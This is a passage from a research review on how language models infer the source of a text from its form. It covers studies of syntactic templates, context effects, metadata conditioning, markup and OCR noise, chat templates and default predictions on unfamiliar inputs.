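If models use form to infer the source, teaching a model that a certain form goes with a certain subject should make it misread that form when it appears with other subjects. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) ran a close version of this test in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 factual statements from Wikipedia, such as which country a place belongs to or what genre a work has. Each domain of facts had its own syntactic template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was deliberately vague, so the words gave little hint of the subject. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country.

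The researchers then asked for the same facts in other forms. They replaced words with synonyms, paraphrased the sentence to change its grammatical pattern, or used a template from another domain. They also scrambled the wording by putting random words into the familiar pattern. The table gives the share of correct answers for the assistant versions of the models.

| Model size (parameters) | Familiar template | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Another domain's template | Scrambled wording |
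|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The models had learned the facts, since they could supply them in the familiar template, and the synonym scores show that they had not just memorised exact wording. Switching to another domain's template cut the score roughly in half. Base models showed a similar drop, from 0.91 to 0.94 on the familiar template to 0.35 to 0.47 on another domain's.

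The paraphrases help separate misleading form from merely unfamiliar form. In the largest model, a new sentence pattern lowered the score by 10 points, whereas a pattern from the wrong domain lowered it by 54. The mixture account predicts this difference, because only the second pattern is evidence that the text belongs to another domain. In the smallest model, the two losses were 40 and 51 points, so most of the loss from the wrong-domain pattern could come from unfamiliarity alone.

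Some wrong answers also fit the borrowed template. When the template came from the domain about what kind of thing something is, a model linked Catalonia to "province" instead of Spain. Other errors in the short random sample that Shaib and colleagues printed fit no domain, such as "a white light" for an Iranian county.

In their controlled tests, scores on scrambled wording were only 0.13 to 0.24, so a familiar grammatical pattern was not enough without sensible words. Their paper opens with an example in which a model still answers "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the grammatical pattern of "Where is Paris located?". Zewe, in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an MIT News article, likewise wrote that models often gave the right answer to complete nonsense. The controlled results don't support this as a general description.

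But replacing words with their opposites left scores at 0.90 or above, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as syntax overriding meaning. That interpretation may be too strong, because in one antonym version a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment" from its country, and the two negatives nearly cancel out.

The evidence from models outside this artificial setting is harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues tested models on classifying the sentiment of tweets. When the template came from the wrong domain, accuracy with synonym prompts fell from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B. However, they classed a template as "in-domain" for an item if the model had answered that item correctly with it, and as "cross-domain" if it had not. A template that simply works badly for an item would be classed as cross-domain, and its synonym version would probably work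 badly too, so some of the gap comes from how the templates were sorted.

Another reason Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative is that they don't know whether those models trained on the relevant data. They didn't test reasoning models. They also found that borrowed templates could change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

### Ungrammatical text before a sentence

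An earlier experiment, reported in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2022), changed only the text before a sentence. The researchers gave models pairs of sentences that differ only in a grammatical error, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and counted a model as passing if it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability. They then placed up to about 1,000 tokens of other text before both sentences and measured how the pass rate changed. They tested GPT-2 and five OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, all small and old by current standards.

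Adding correct sentences of the same grammatical type to the context raised accuracy by up to 20 points. In the largest OPT model, incorrect sentences of the same type lowered accuracy by more than 70 points once the context exceeded 700 tokens. Sentences with different kinds of error lowered that model's accuracy by up to 20 points. Unrelated Wikipedia text of any length made almost no difference.

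With matching errors, the models preferred the wrong sentence of the two far more often than chance. A model that was only confused would have chosen at random. This resembles the third row of the worked example, where a new expectation replaces the old one. The text appears to come from a writer who makes a particular mistake, so the model predicts that mistake again. Zheng and colleagues saw the same tendency when base models continued oddly split words with misspellings.

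The Wikipedia result matters as much as the large drop. The passages were unrelated to the test sentences but grammatical, so they gave no reason to expect errors. Context hurt performance only when it carried evidence about the next sentence, so a mismatch between the two was not enough.

The effect was strongest in the largest model. Greater sensitivity to context helps a model continue a document consistently, but also makes it continue the document's faults. Sinha and colleagues showed that shared words and grammatical relations don't explain the results, and concluded that the models were learning from the context. They did not show that this learning involves guessing about the writer. The models might simply have extended an abstract pattern, as people tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard.

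### When the input is hard to use

Bayesian reasoning predicts that the prior has more influence when evidence is weak, so a model that has difficulty working out what an unusual input says should rely more on its expectations about likely output. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports results of this kind from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One task was decoding a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the same sentence shifted by 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

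The second output is fluent and even begins with the right letter. GPT-4 got the content of the message wrong but still followed the prior that a message is a plausible English sentence. In this case the unusual input made that prior stronger, in the sense that the prior had more influence on the output.

McCoy and colleagues also varied how probable the text was while keeping the task the same:

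| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy with probable text | Accuracy with improbable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Output | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

These tasks have a single correct answer that a simple program could compute, so probability should not matter. Output probability had a larger effect overall than input probability. This limits what the study implies about odd formatting, because stray markup around the boiling-point question makes the input less probable but does not make the correct answer itself any less common.

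The improbable text in these experiments was usually a strange sequence of words, not text with damaged formatting. McCoy and colleagues left the effects of assistant training for future work, and the percentages describe only the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Chess in two notations

Chess was a popular example of format sensitivity in 2023 and 2024. The forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT was notorious for making illegal moves but could play a reasonable game with the right prompt. A later correction to the post adds that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting, consistently made legal moves and played at the level of a strong club player.

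Another forum post, *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, from a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, compared formats directly. It took positions from human and computer chess games and asked the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo for the next move. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single line of standard notation, such as `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6`. Others gave the same moves as alternating messages between user and assistant.

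Among prompts that almost always produced a valid move of some kind, the best led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%. The move-by-move prompts generally did worse than the single-line ones. Fine-tuning the model separately on each type of prompt removed most of the differences between wordings of the single-line prompt, but the gap between single-line and move-by-move prompts remained.

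The mixture account may explain this. Games in standard notation mostly come from tournaments and databases, where the moves are legal and often good, while chess moves inside a conversation could come from anyone. The researchers found some support for this, since the model chose better moves when it continued games between strong players than games between weak ones. But games between weak players also reach messier positions, which may be harder to play well. When its prompt began with a header for a world championship match, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves in at most about 0.25% of cases. The header is also evidence about the source, but the comparison changed both the model and the layout, so it doesn't show how much the header contributed.

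One commenter on *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* suggested a simpler explanation, that the model had learned chess mainly in one notation and never fully connected the skill to other layouts. The commenter reasoned that GPT-3.5 had probably trained on a huge amount of chess in that notation. The commenter also thought the title claimed too much, and suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes a model only lightly.

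A follow-up in November 2024 suggests that prompting can narrow the gap. Willison (2024) summarises experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who concluded that presenting the game as a chat makes models play much worse. With extensive work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play nearly as well as the older completion model. GPT-4o evidently still had the skill, which is consistent with both explanations. The results concern only one company's models and are now mainly of historical interest.

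### When the account explains and when it only redescribes

The mixture account is easy to apply after the fact. It can explain a drop in accuracy as the model inferring a worse source, and stable accuracy as agreement between the sources. It is also compatible with entropy rising or falling. If the sources and likelihoods can be chosen freely, the formula can reproduce any next-token distribution, so a good fit alone is not evidence that the account is correct.

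The chess results are mostly redescription in this sense, because nobody measured before the experiment how often each layout appeared in the training data or how well people played in the games that used it. For McCoy and colleagues' results, there were advance predictions based on the general principle that probable text is easier for models, but these don't require the model to infer a source.

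Shaib and colleagues' experiment on sentence patterns is much stronger evidence, because they created the link between form and subject themselves and could then check whether it misled the models. Sinha and colleagues' results are also informative, because the account correctly predicts that matching errors do more harm than unrelated text. But a direct association between a sentence pattern and a type of answer would also produce Shaib and colleagues' results, without any separate estimate of the source in the network.

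A stricter test would measure the parts of the formula separately. With an open base model, researchers could put an explicit label such as "help page" or "corrupted web data" before an oddly formatted question, then record how probable the formatting is under each label and how probable the right answer is after the question. They could combine these measurements with an estimate of the prior to predict the probability of the right answer when there is no label. If the model's actual probability is much lower, something other than source inference is reducing it, such as a failure to recover the words.

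## Markup, metadata and chat templates

Putting an explicit source label before a question would show how much a model's answer depends on its guess about the source. Several research groups have included such labels in pretraining, and their results are a good guide to how a stray header can affect a model. A header is metadata, which is information about a document, such as its web address, author or date. Markup, which describes a document's layout, and chat templates, which mark who is speaking in a conversation, can also indicate what kind of text the model has been given. The model processes all three as tokens, even though people tend to skip them.

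### Training on labelled documents

Developers usually discard web addresses before pretraining, so a model reads an article without seeing which site it came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put this information back. They began each document with a line naming its website and trained the model to predict the document but not the label. If c is the label and x_t is the document's tth token, the training loss is

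−Σ_t log p(x_t | c, x_1, …, x_(t−1))

In terms of the mixture formula, the label gives the model the source that it would otherwise have to infer. Gao and colleagues trace the idea of labelling documents to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put a "control code", such as the source website, before each document so that users could later steer the output by typing a code.

Gao and colleagues left the labels out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also learn to work without them. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text.

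They also added an address to the test questions, choosing one to suit each test. Some addresses were invented, such as "factquizmaster" for a test of science facts. The label-trained model's average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model's rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

The address had more influence when the prompt contained no worked examples. The table shows the label-trained model's accuracy with no address, with 4chan's address (a message board known for offensive posts), and with Fact Monster's address (a trivia site).

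| Test | No address | 4chan | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science exam | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| Harder science exam | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Science facts | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% |

Accuracy differs by 4 to 7 points between the two sites, even though the questions and correct answers are the same in every column. The mixture account predicts this difference if the model has learned how often each kind of site is right. The results for invented addresses suggest that the model also responds to the words in an address, since it cannot have learned anything about a site that does not exist.

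It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary models. Gao and colleagues reported the 4chan comparison only for the label-trained model, but they found that a prompt containing only Wikipedia's address made the ordinary model's output less toxic. One explanation for the difference is that a label matters most when there is little other evidence about the source. If a label is ten times as likely under one source as under another, it raises the first source's weight from 50% to 91%, but from 99% to only 99.9%. The ordinary model's test prompts included five worked examples, which already showed what kind of text to expect.

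### When the label is missing

If a model has always seen labels, text without one is an unusual input. Gao and colleagues trained one model with labels throughout training and tested it without them. It averaged 50.3%, more than 5 points below the ordinary model. On the harder science exam, it scored 28.8%, while the ordinary model scored 42.7%.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial text to study the problem, so they knew the true source of every sequence. There were 32 possible grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half the training sequences had labels that revealed some or all of the choices, and the other half had blanks in the same positions. The researchers then gave each model the opening symbols of a new sequence, without labels, and checked whether it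 could finish the sequence grammatically.

| Choices revealed in training | 5 opening symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The models trained with detailed labels almost always failed when the prompt had only five symbols, but they recovered when it was longer. Higuchi and colleagues also trained probes to read the grammar from the models' hidden states. On the shortest prompts, the probes did no better than chance for the models trained with detailed labels, but they did better for the model trained without labels. So the models trained with detailed labels had not learned to identify a source from a little text, perhaps because the labels had so often made that unnecessary.

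All four models had about the same average next-token loss on unlabelled text, so a researcher who looked only at that average would have missed the failure.

These results are good evidence that small networks can carry an estimate of the source and that their output gets worse without one, but they come from a toy world where the source fully determines the rules. The effect is milder on real web text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and left 10% of the documents unlabelled throughout. Training with full web addresses raised the average on nine tests from 46.7% to 47.8% when prompts included five examples. With no examples, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%, so short prompts removed the benefit but did no damage.

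Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method. In their tests, the method scored 46.7%, the same as ordinary training. However, Fan and colleagues used different training data and evaluation software, and differences of a point between single training runs are easy to over-interpret.

The type of label matters too. Fan and colleagues found that ratings of educational quality and broad categories of topic and format did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) similarly found that only fine-grained metadata helped. But broad labels could still steer the output, and Fan and colleagues strengthened the labels' influence with the same arithmetic that Douglas and colleagues used to strengthen an instruction. A header can therefore influence what a model writes even if training with such headers was no faster.

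### Headers that should change the answer

Some headers should change the answer, as the date line does for the question about the prime minister. A model that ignored every header would be less sensitive to formatting but also less useful.

An experiment on stray metadata has to use questions whose answers do not depend on the metadata. The science exams in Gao and colleagues' comparison mostly meet this condition, because the melting point of iron is the same whether the header names 4chan or a trivia site. Questions about prices, office-holders or local law would not meet it. If accuracy changed on those questions, the model might be using the header correctly while the answer key was out of date.

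User details raise the same difficulty, because a detail could be useful context in one prompt and noise in the next. A user's age, for example, is relevant to a question about medicine doses but not to long division.

### The same content in different markup

Here is one fact in five common formats:

- Plain text: `Water boils at 100 °C.`
- Markdown: `**Water** boils at 100 °C.`
- JSON: `{"substance": "water", "boiling_point_c": 100}`
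- XML: `<substance><name>water</name><boils>100</boils></substance>`
- HTML: `<tr><td>water</td><td>100</td></tr>`

All five are common in web pages, software documentation or code, so a model has probably seen a lot of each. YAML, another common format, is similar to JSON but uses indentation instead of most brackets.

Familiarity with a format doesn't seem to be all that matters, because the format that works better for a model can change with the task. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024), the two weaker of four models scored about 56% with YAML and 50% with Markdown on a broad multiple-choice exam. On the HumanEval programming exercises, the same models scored about 11 points higher with Markdown than with YAML.

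The two stronger models differed by less than a point on the exam. On the programming exercises, scores were higher with Markdown by about 1 point for one of them and 7 for the other. The margins of error on those scores are 4 to 5 points, so the 1-point gap may be noise.

*PromptResponse* (2026) compared five versions of the same programming exercises: the original, JSON, Markdown, YAML and a version rewritten by a language model. The three standard formats improved results slightly at best, with JSON the most consistent, and the rewritten version did worse than the original. A format's effect thus seems to depend on how well it suits the task and the model, and little on unfamiliarity when all the formats are common.

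### Scanning errors and lost information

A model's errors on damaged documents are harder to interpret because the damage often removes content. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts page images into text, may read "1.5" as "15" or merge two columns. If the model then gives the wrong answer, the cause is missing evidence, and the model may still handle odd text well.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, separated the two problems. They collected 8,561 page images from sources such as textbooks, newspapers and financial reports, with 8,498 questions about them. A retriever searched the converted text for relevant passages, and a language model answered from those passages. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct one. The average score was 36.1 with text checked by people and 31.1 with text from the best OCR system.

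They then created two kinds of damage:

- **Semantic noise** changed the content. The researchers added watermarks, faded ink and similar flaws to the page images, then ran three OCR systems on them and kept the errors.
- **Formatting noise** changed only the form. They added or removed commands for bold, italics and spacing, and converted tables and formulas from one format to another.

To compare similar amounts of semantic and formatting noise, the researchers counted a question as affected if less than 95% of the passage containing its answer survived in order. Once semantic noise affected more than 60% of questions, performance fell by nearly half for most retrievers and language models. Formatting noise hardly changed performance on questions about ordinary prose. For questions about tables, formulas and charts, it lowered performance by up to 9.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 7% for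 the much larger Qwen2-72B. The biggest loss from formatting noise, 12.7%, was in a retriever. Odd markup can lead to a wrong answer if it stops the retriever from finding the right passage for the language model.

Some of the formatting noise also removed information. When the models read tables directly, they did worse with Markdown than with HTML or LaTeX, a typesetting format. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Markdown's lack of merged cells. When a table is converted from HTML to Markdown, a heading that spans three columns is no longer linked to all three.

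The number of wrong characters is also a poor guide to the harm. The OCR system MinerU made fewer character errors than Marker, but retrieval scored 50.1 with MinerU's text and 56.6 with Marker's. One wrong digit in a table can matter more than a hundred misplaced spaces. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) cites studies in which scanning errors reduced the accuracy of retrieval and question answering. Because such errors can change what a text says, these studies do not show that models are sensitive to odd-looking text as such.

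### Broken tags

There is less evidence about malformed markup, such as the mismatched tags around the boiling-point question. Zhang and colleagues added formatting noise to the retrieved documents but not to the questions. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) tested base models on classification tasks after corrupting the prompts with a random mix of invisible characters, markup wrappers and keyboard typos. On average, Llama-3.1-8B lost 21.3% of its accuracy, Olmo-3-7B lost 26.9% and Qwen-3-8B lost 2.8%.

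These averages overstate the usual harm, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the damage reduced accuracy by more than 1%. Before this filtering, Llama's accuracy rose on 8 of 24 tasks when they changed only separators and numbering styles. The experiment also can't show how much of the loss came from markup, because the invisible characters and typos broke up words as well.

Zhou and colleagues' analysis of the errors is useful whichever change caused them. Let M(x) be the model's score for an answer to a clean prompt x, and M(x + δ) its score after a random change δ. For many of the internal features and scores they examined, the average of M(x + δ) − M(x) was not close to zero, as it would be if the changes only scattered the scores. Random changes can therefore push a model towards a particular answer as well as make its answers less reliable.

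Zhang and colleagues' results on prose suggest that broken tags around a question cause a small drop in performance if the question's words are intact. This is an extrapolation, because a bold command in a document is tidier than an unclosed table tag.

### What a chat template contains

During post-training, developers wrap every example conversation in a fixed set of markers, many of which are special tokens that ordinary text does not contain. A typical prompt reaches the model in this order:

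1. a token that marks the start of the text
2. a marker that opens the system's turn, the developer's instructions and a closing marker
3. a marker that opens the user's turn, the question and a closing marker
4. a marker that opens the assistant's turn, after which the model writes its answer

Users of a chat website never see any of this, because the company's software adds it. Mistakes happen when developers run a model themselves.

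| Mistake | How it can happen | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| No role markers | A program sends the bare question | Text with no indication of who is speaking |
| No opening for the assistant's turn | The program stops after the user's message | A conversation in which anyone might speak next |
| Doubled start token | Two pieces of software each add one | A sequence that was rare or absent in training |
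| Another model's template | A developer changes models but keeps the old code | Unknown markers, usually split into ordinary tokens |

A missing marker can change a model's behaviour because an assistant is still a network that continues text. The post-training examples that taught it to answer questions contained the template, so the habit may depend partly on the markers. Without them, a question could plausibly be followed by an answer or by another question, as on an exam sheet. The marker that opens the assistant's turn practically rules out another question.

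The markers do not have to be special tokens, since plain "Question" and "Answer" labels were enough in Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

### Measured losses from template errors

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, measured the effect of leaving markers off part of the input. The test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from two passages. The models received the passages either in a system message or as raw text, and the question always came as a normal user message.

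| Model | Questions | No passages | Passages in a system message | Passages as raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 500 | 28.4% | 65.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 29.5% | 61.5% | 56.0% |

Pustovit computed the model's internal results for the passages in advance and loaded them before each question. This should not change the output, because each token in these models depends only on the tokens before it. When the passages had their markers, loading the precomputed results left the output unchanged on all 700 questions. The loss of about 6 points therefore comes from the missing markers.

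The models were clearly still acting as assistants, since even as raw text, the passages improved accuracy by 31 points for Qwen and 26 for Llama. Losses were largest on questions that required connecting two passages, at 6.4 points for Qwen and 7.4 for Llama. On questions that compared two things, Qwen lost 4.8 points and Llama lost none.

Pustovit proposes that the markers act as "mode switches" that determine how the model treats what follows, but the experiment did not test this. The loss might also come from the abrupt join, since raw text running straight into a user's turn was probably rare in the models' training data.

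Pustovit found by accident that applying Llama's template separately to the system message and the question inserted a second start token and an empty system header. This lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points, which is only three answers out of 200. Qwen's template did not have this fault.

The correct template can also make a model perform worse. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 maths problems each, with one worked example in every prompt. All six were less accurate with their own chat template than without it, usually substantially. A worked example followed by a new problem looks like a textbook page, which a model can continue, so the template may have added an unnecessary conversation. In Dynomight's chess experiments, GPT-4o also played worse when the game was formatted as a chat.

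So text continuation does not always make an assistant perform worse, and accuracy cannot show whether a model has returned to it. That requires a comparison with a base model, which *LLM DNA* (2025) comes closer to making. It describes a method for identifying related models from their responses. The method was 1 to 3% more accurate without the chat template, perhaps because assistants then resemble their base models more closely. But the gain is smaller than the reported variation in the scores, and the method also compares models from different families, so this is only weak evidence.

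## What a network predicts far from its training data

A model can only guess the source of a text if it extracts some evidence from the text. If a prompt is so unfamiliar that the network gets little from it, the network still has to produce a next-token distribution. Its output may drift towards the default prediction, the best guess available without using the input, as Kang and colleagues reported in 2023. But an older theorem about a common type of network shows that confidence can approach 100% far from the training data. Most of the evidence for both behaviours comes from image classifiers.

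### The best guess without the input

The technical name for the default prediction is the optimal constant solution. For training examples with correct answers y₁ to y_N, it is

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

where L(f, y_i) is the loss, or penalty, for giving the output f when the correct answer is y_i. A trained network can give a different output for every input, whereas f has to be the same for all of them.

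Suppose a network sorts customer messages into four classes, and the training data is 40% billing, 30% delivery, 20% returns and 10% complaints. If the loss is the surprise of the correct class in bits, some constant predictions cost more than others:

| Constant prediction | Billing | Delivery | Returns | Complaints | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain of billing | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4.0 bits |
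| Equal chances | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| Training proportions | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.85 bits |

The training proportions are the constant prediction with the lowest average loss, so a network that had fully reverted to its default would predict 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for every message, including one about a lost parcel.

The default depends on the loss. If a network predicts a number and the loss is the squared error, the default is the average of the training answers. Some networks also predict how far off their number might be. Their default is the average and spread of all the training answers, so they report more uncertainty when they revert to it.

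### Drift towards the default

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar versions of the same tasks, such as sketches instead of photographs, or skin images from patients in other countries. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was with a classifier that tries to distinguish it from the training data. For classifiers, they measured the distance from the default as

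D = Σ_k p_k log₂(p_k / q_k)

where p_k is the network's probability for class k and q_k is the default's. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, which here is bits.) In the customer-message example, a network that is 97% sure of billing is 1.1 bits from the default. One that predicts 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% is only 0.03 bits away.

The predictions got closer to the default as the test sets became less familiar, for all three loss functions in the study. This does not seem to be a side effect of networks producing smaller numbers for unfamiliar images, because networks that predicted their own uncertainty gave larger uncertainty values for those images.

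Kang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the unfamiliarity score. If the training photographs show all kinds of weather and the test photographs show only sunshine, the classifier can easily distinguish the two sets, although the network should do well on both. Comparing distances also requires the test sets to have roughly the same mix of correct answers.

Kang and colleagues had much less evidence for text, which appeared in only one of their eight datasets. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model and the only transformer in the study, to classify Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar reviews came from different users, so they did not specifically test odd formatting. To make the difference larger, the researchers kept only the reviews that DistilBERT had misclassified. This may have brought the predictions closer to the default, since classifiers tend to be less confident when they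 are wrong.

### Why the signal fades

A layer in a neural network typically computes Wφ(x) + b and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Here φ(x) is the layer's representation of the input, W is a matrix of learned weights, and b is the bias, which is the same for every input. Kang and colleagues found that Wφ(x) shrank in the later layers as they rotated images or added noise.

The researchers' explanation is that training inputs occupy a small set of directions in the network's internal space, and the weights mainly pass on signals in those directions. Unfamiliar inputs point partly in other directions, so each layer loses some of the signal, and the loss accumulates until the biases determine most of the output. When the researchers computed the networks' output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, it closely matched the default.

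In the customer-message example, suppose the biases alone produce the training proportions, and a complaint adds a signal of strength s to the complaint score. The network converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so raising a class's score by s multiplies its odds by eˢ.

| Signal strength | Probability of complaints | Probability of billing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98% | 1% |
| 3 | 69% | 14% |
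| 1 | 23% | 34% |
| 0 | 10% | 40% |

At a strength of 1, billing is already the most likely class, even though the message still more than doubles the probability of complaints. So a network can start giving the most common answer well before the signal from the input disappears.

Kang and colleagues made these internal measurements on small networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, then found the same pattern in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. They also proved a related result for a simplified type of network. After training, each layer of such a network passes on only a narrow set of directions, so an input that misses them at any layer produces a small output. In the version with a bias, the training examples closest to the decision boundary determine the bias, so it matches the default only if those examples have about the same mix of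 labels as the whole training set.

Adversarial images of digits were an exception, producing larger signals than ordinary digits and moving the predictions further from the default. Another exception, this time without an adversary, occurred in a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blur weakened the signal, but random specks strengthened it and made the network predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

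The specks were unusual for that network, but they resembled a feature it relied on. Odd formatting could affect a language model in the same way. Broken HTML, for example, could be strong evidence that the input is the source of a web page. The model's output would then become more like a web page, as the mixture account predicts, and less like any default that ignores the input.

### Unfamiliar questions and Llama 2

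Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for a similar default in Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning can easily teach a model to answer a question if pretraining gave it the relevant knowledge. If pretraining did not, the model can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The researchers call this a "blind guess":

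P_unf = argmin_P Σ_(i ∈ D_unf) L(P, s_i)

Here D_unf is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and s_i is the target answer or reward for example i. The formula is almost the same as the one for the optimal constant solution, but the sum covers only D_unf. A small part of the training data could therefore determine how the model responds when it lacks knowledge.

They tested this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct answer a probability below about 70%. They fine-tuned one version of the model on answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For another version, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

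Both versions favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the evenly trained version moved towards 25% for each letter and the other version moved towards 50% B and 50% C, even when the correct answer was A or D. An even split over two letters has 1 bit of entropy, compared with 2 bits for four letters, so the B-and-C version would look more certain at its default even though its output carried no more information about the correct answer.

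The researchers also used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and classed the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A control version was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but not specifically on unfamiliar questions, and its answers did not vary with familiarity. So the model learned when to abstain because the label was paired with unfamiliar questions, not just because the label appeared often enough.

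### Rewards set the default too

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its own answers instead of giving it target answers. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 2 a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often when abstaining earned −3 and abstained more often when it earned 0.

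Kang and colleagues' 2023 experiments on images had produced a similar result. A network predicted the reward for choosing each of ten classes and for abstaining. A correct choice earned +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. Without information from the image, any class has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is the better default. The network abstained more as noise was added to the images, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

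Reward models, the networks that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, also have defaults. In the 2024 experiments, they learned to give correct answers a score of 1 and wrong ones a score of 0. If all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, a reward model tended to give unfamiliar answers high scores at test time, whether or not they were true, and if all were wrong, it tended to give low scores.

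High scores for unverified claims reward a model for inventing facts. The researchers therefore trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by Llama 2. These contained more errors when the subject was unfamiliar, and so received lower scores. They compared this reward model with one trained on text from GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of generated facts that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
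|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's text | 64% | 80% |

The models trained with the cautious reward model wrote less detailed answers about unfamiliar subjects. They produced about as many true facts as the other reinforcement-learning models but many fewer false ones.

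### From unfamiliar content to unfamiliar form

All these questions had unfamiliar content, but their form was familiar because they came from the same collections as the fine-tuning data. Kang and colleagues distinguish them from queries outside the fine-tuning distribution. They say models tend to give nonsensical responses to those queries, but they did not test any. The boiling-point question in broken HTML is the reverse, with very familiar content in an unfamiliar form.

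Applying their result to odd formatting is therefore an inference. If it holds, a model's default response to a badly formatted message would depend on how it learned to handle such messages in fine-tuning. If the developer always answered them with a request for clarification, the model might ask for clarification whenever the input is messy. If the fine-tuning data contained no such messages, the hypothesis does not predict the default.

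The mechanism from 2023 does not carry over directly to Llama 2 either. The model's layers have no bias terms, so any constant contribution would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from tokens that begin every prompt. Llama 2 also rescales its internal signals before each layer's main steps and before the output, which can restore the size of a signal that has shrunk. Signals still faded in small image networks with a similar kind of normalisation, but the 2024 study recorded only Llama 2's outputs, so it doesn't show what happened inside the model.

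### What a language model falls back on

A language model that ignored its prompt would do best by predicting each token according to how common it is. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) identifies a bias in the last part of BERT and GPT-2 that makes common words more probable and rare ones less probable. Biases play a similar role in the image networks.

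*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that as a model's entropy rises, its output moves closer to the token-frequency distribution. Part of this relationship follows from the measure of distance, which equals

D = −H(p) − Σ_k p_k log₂ q_k

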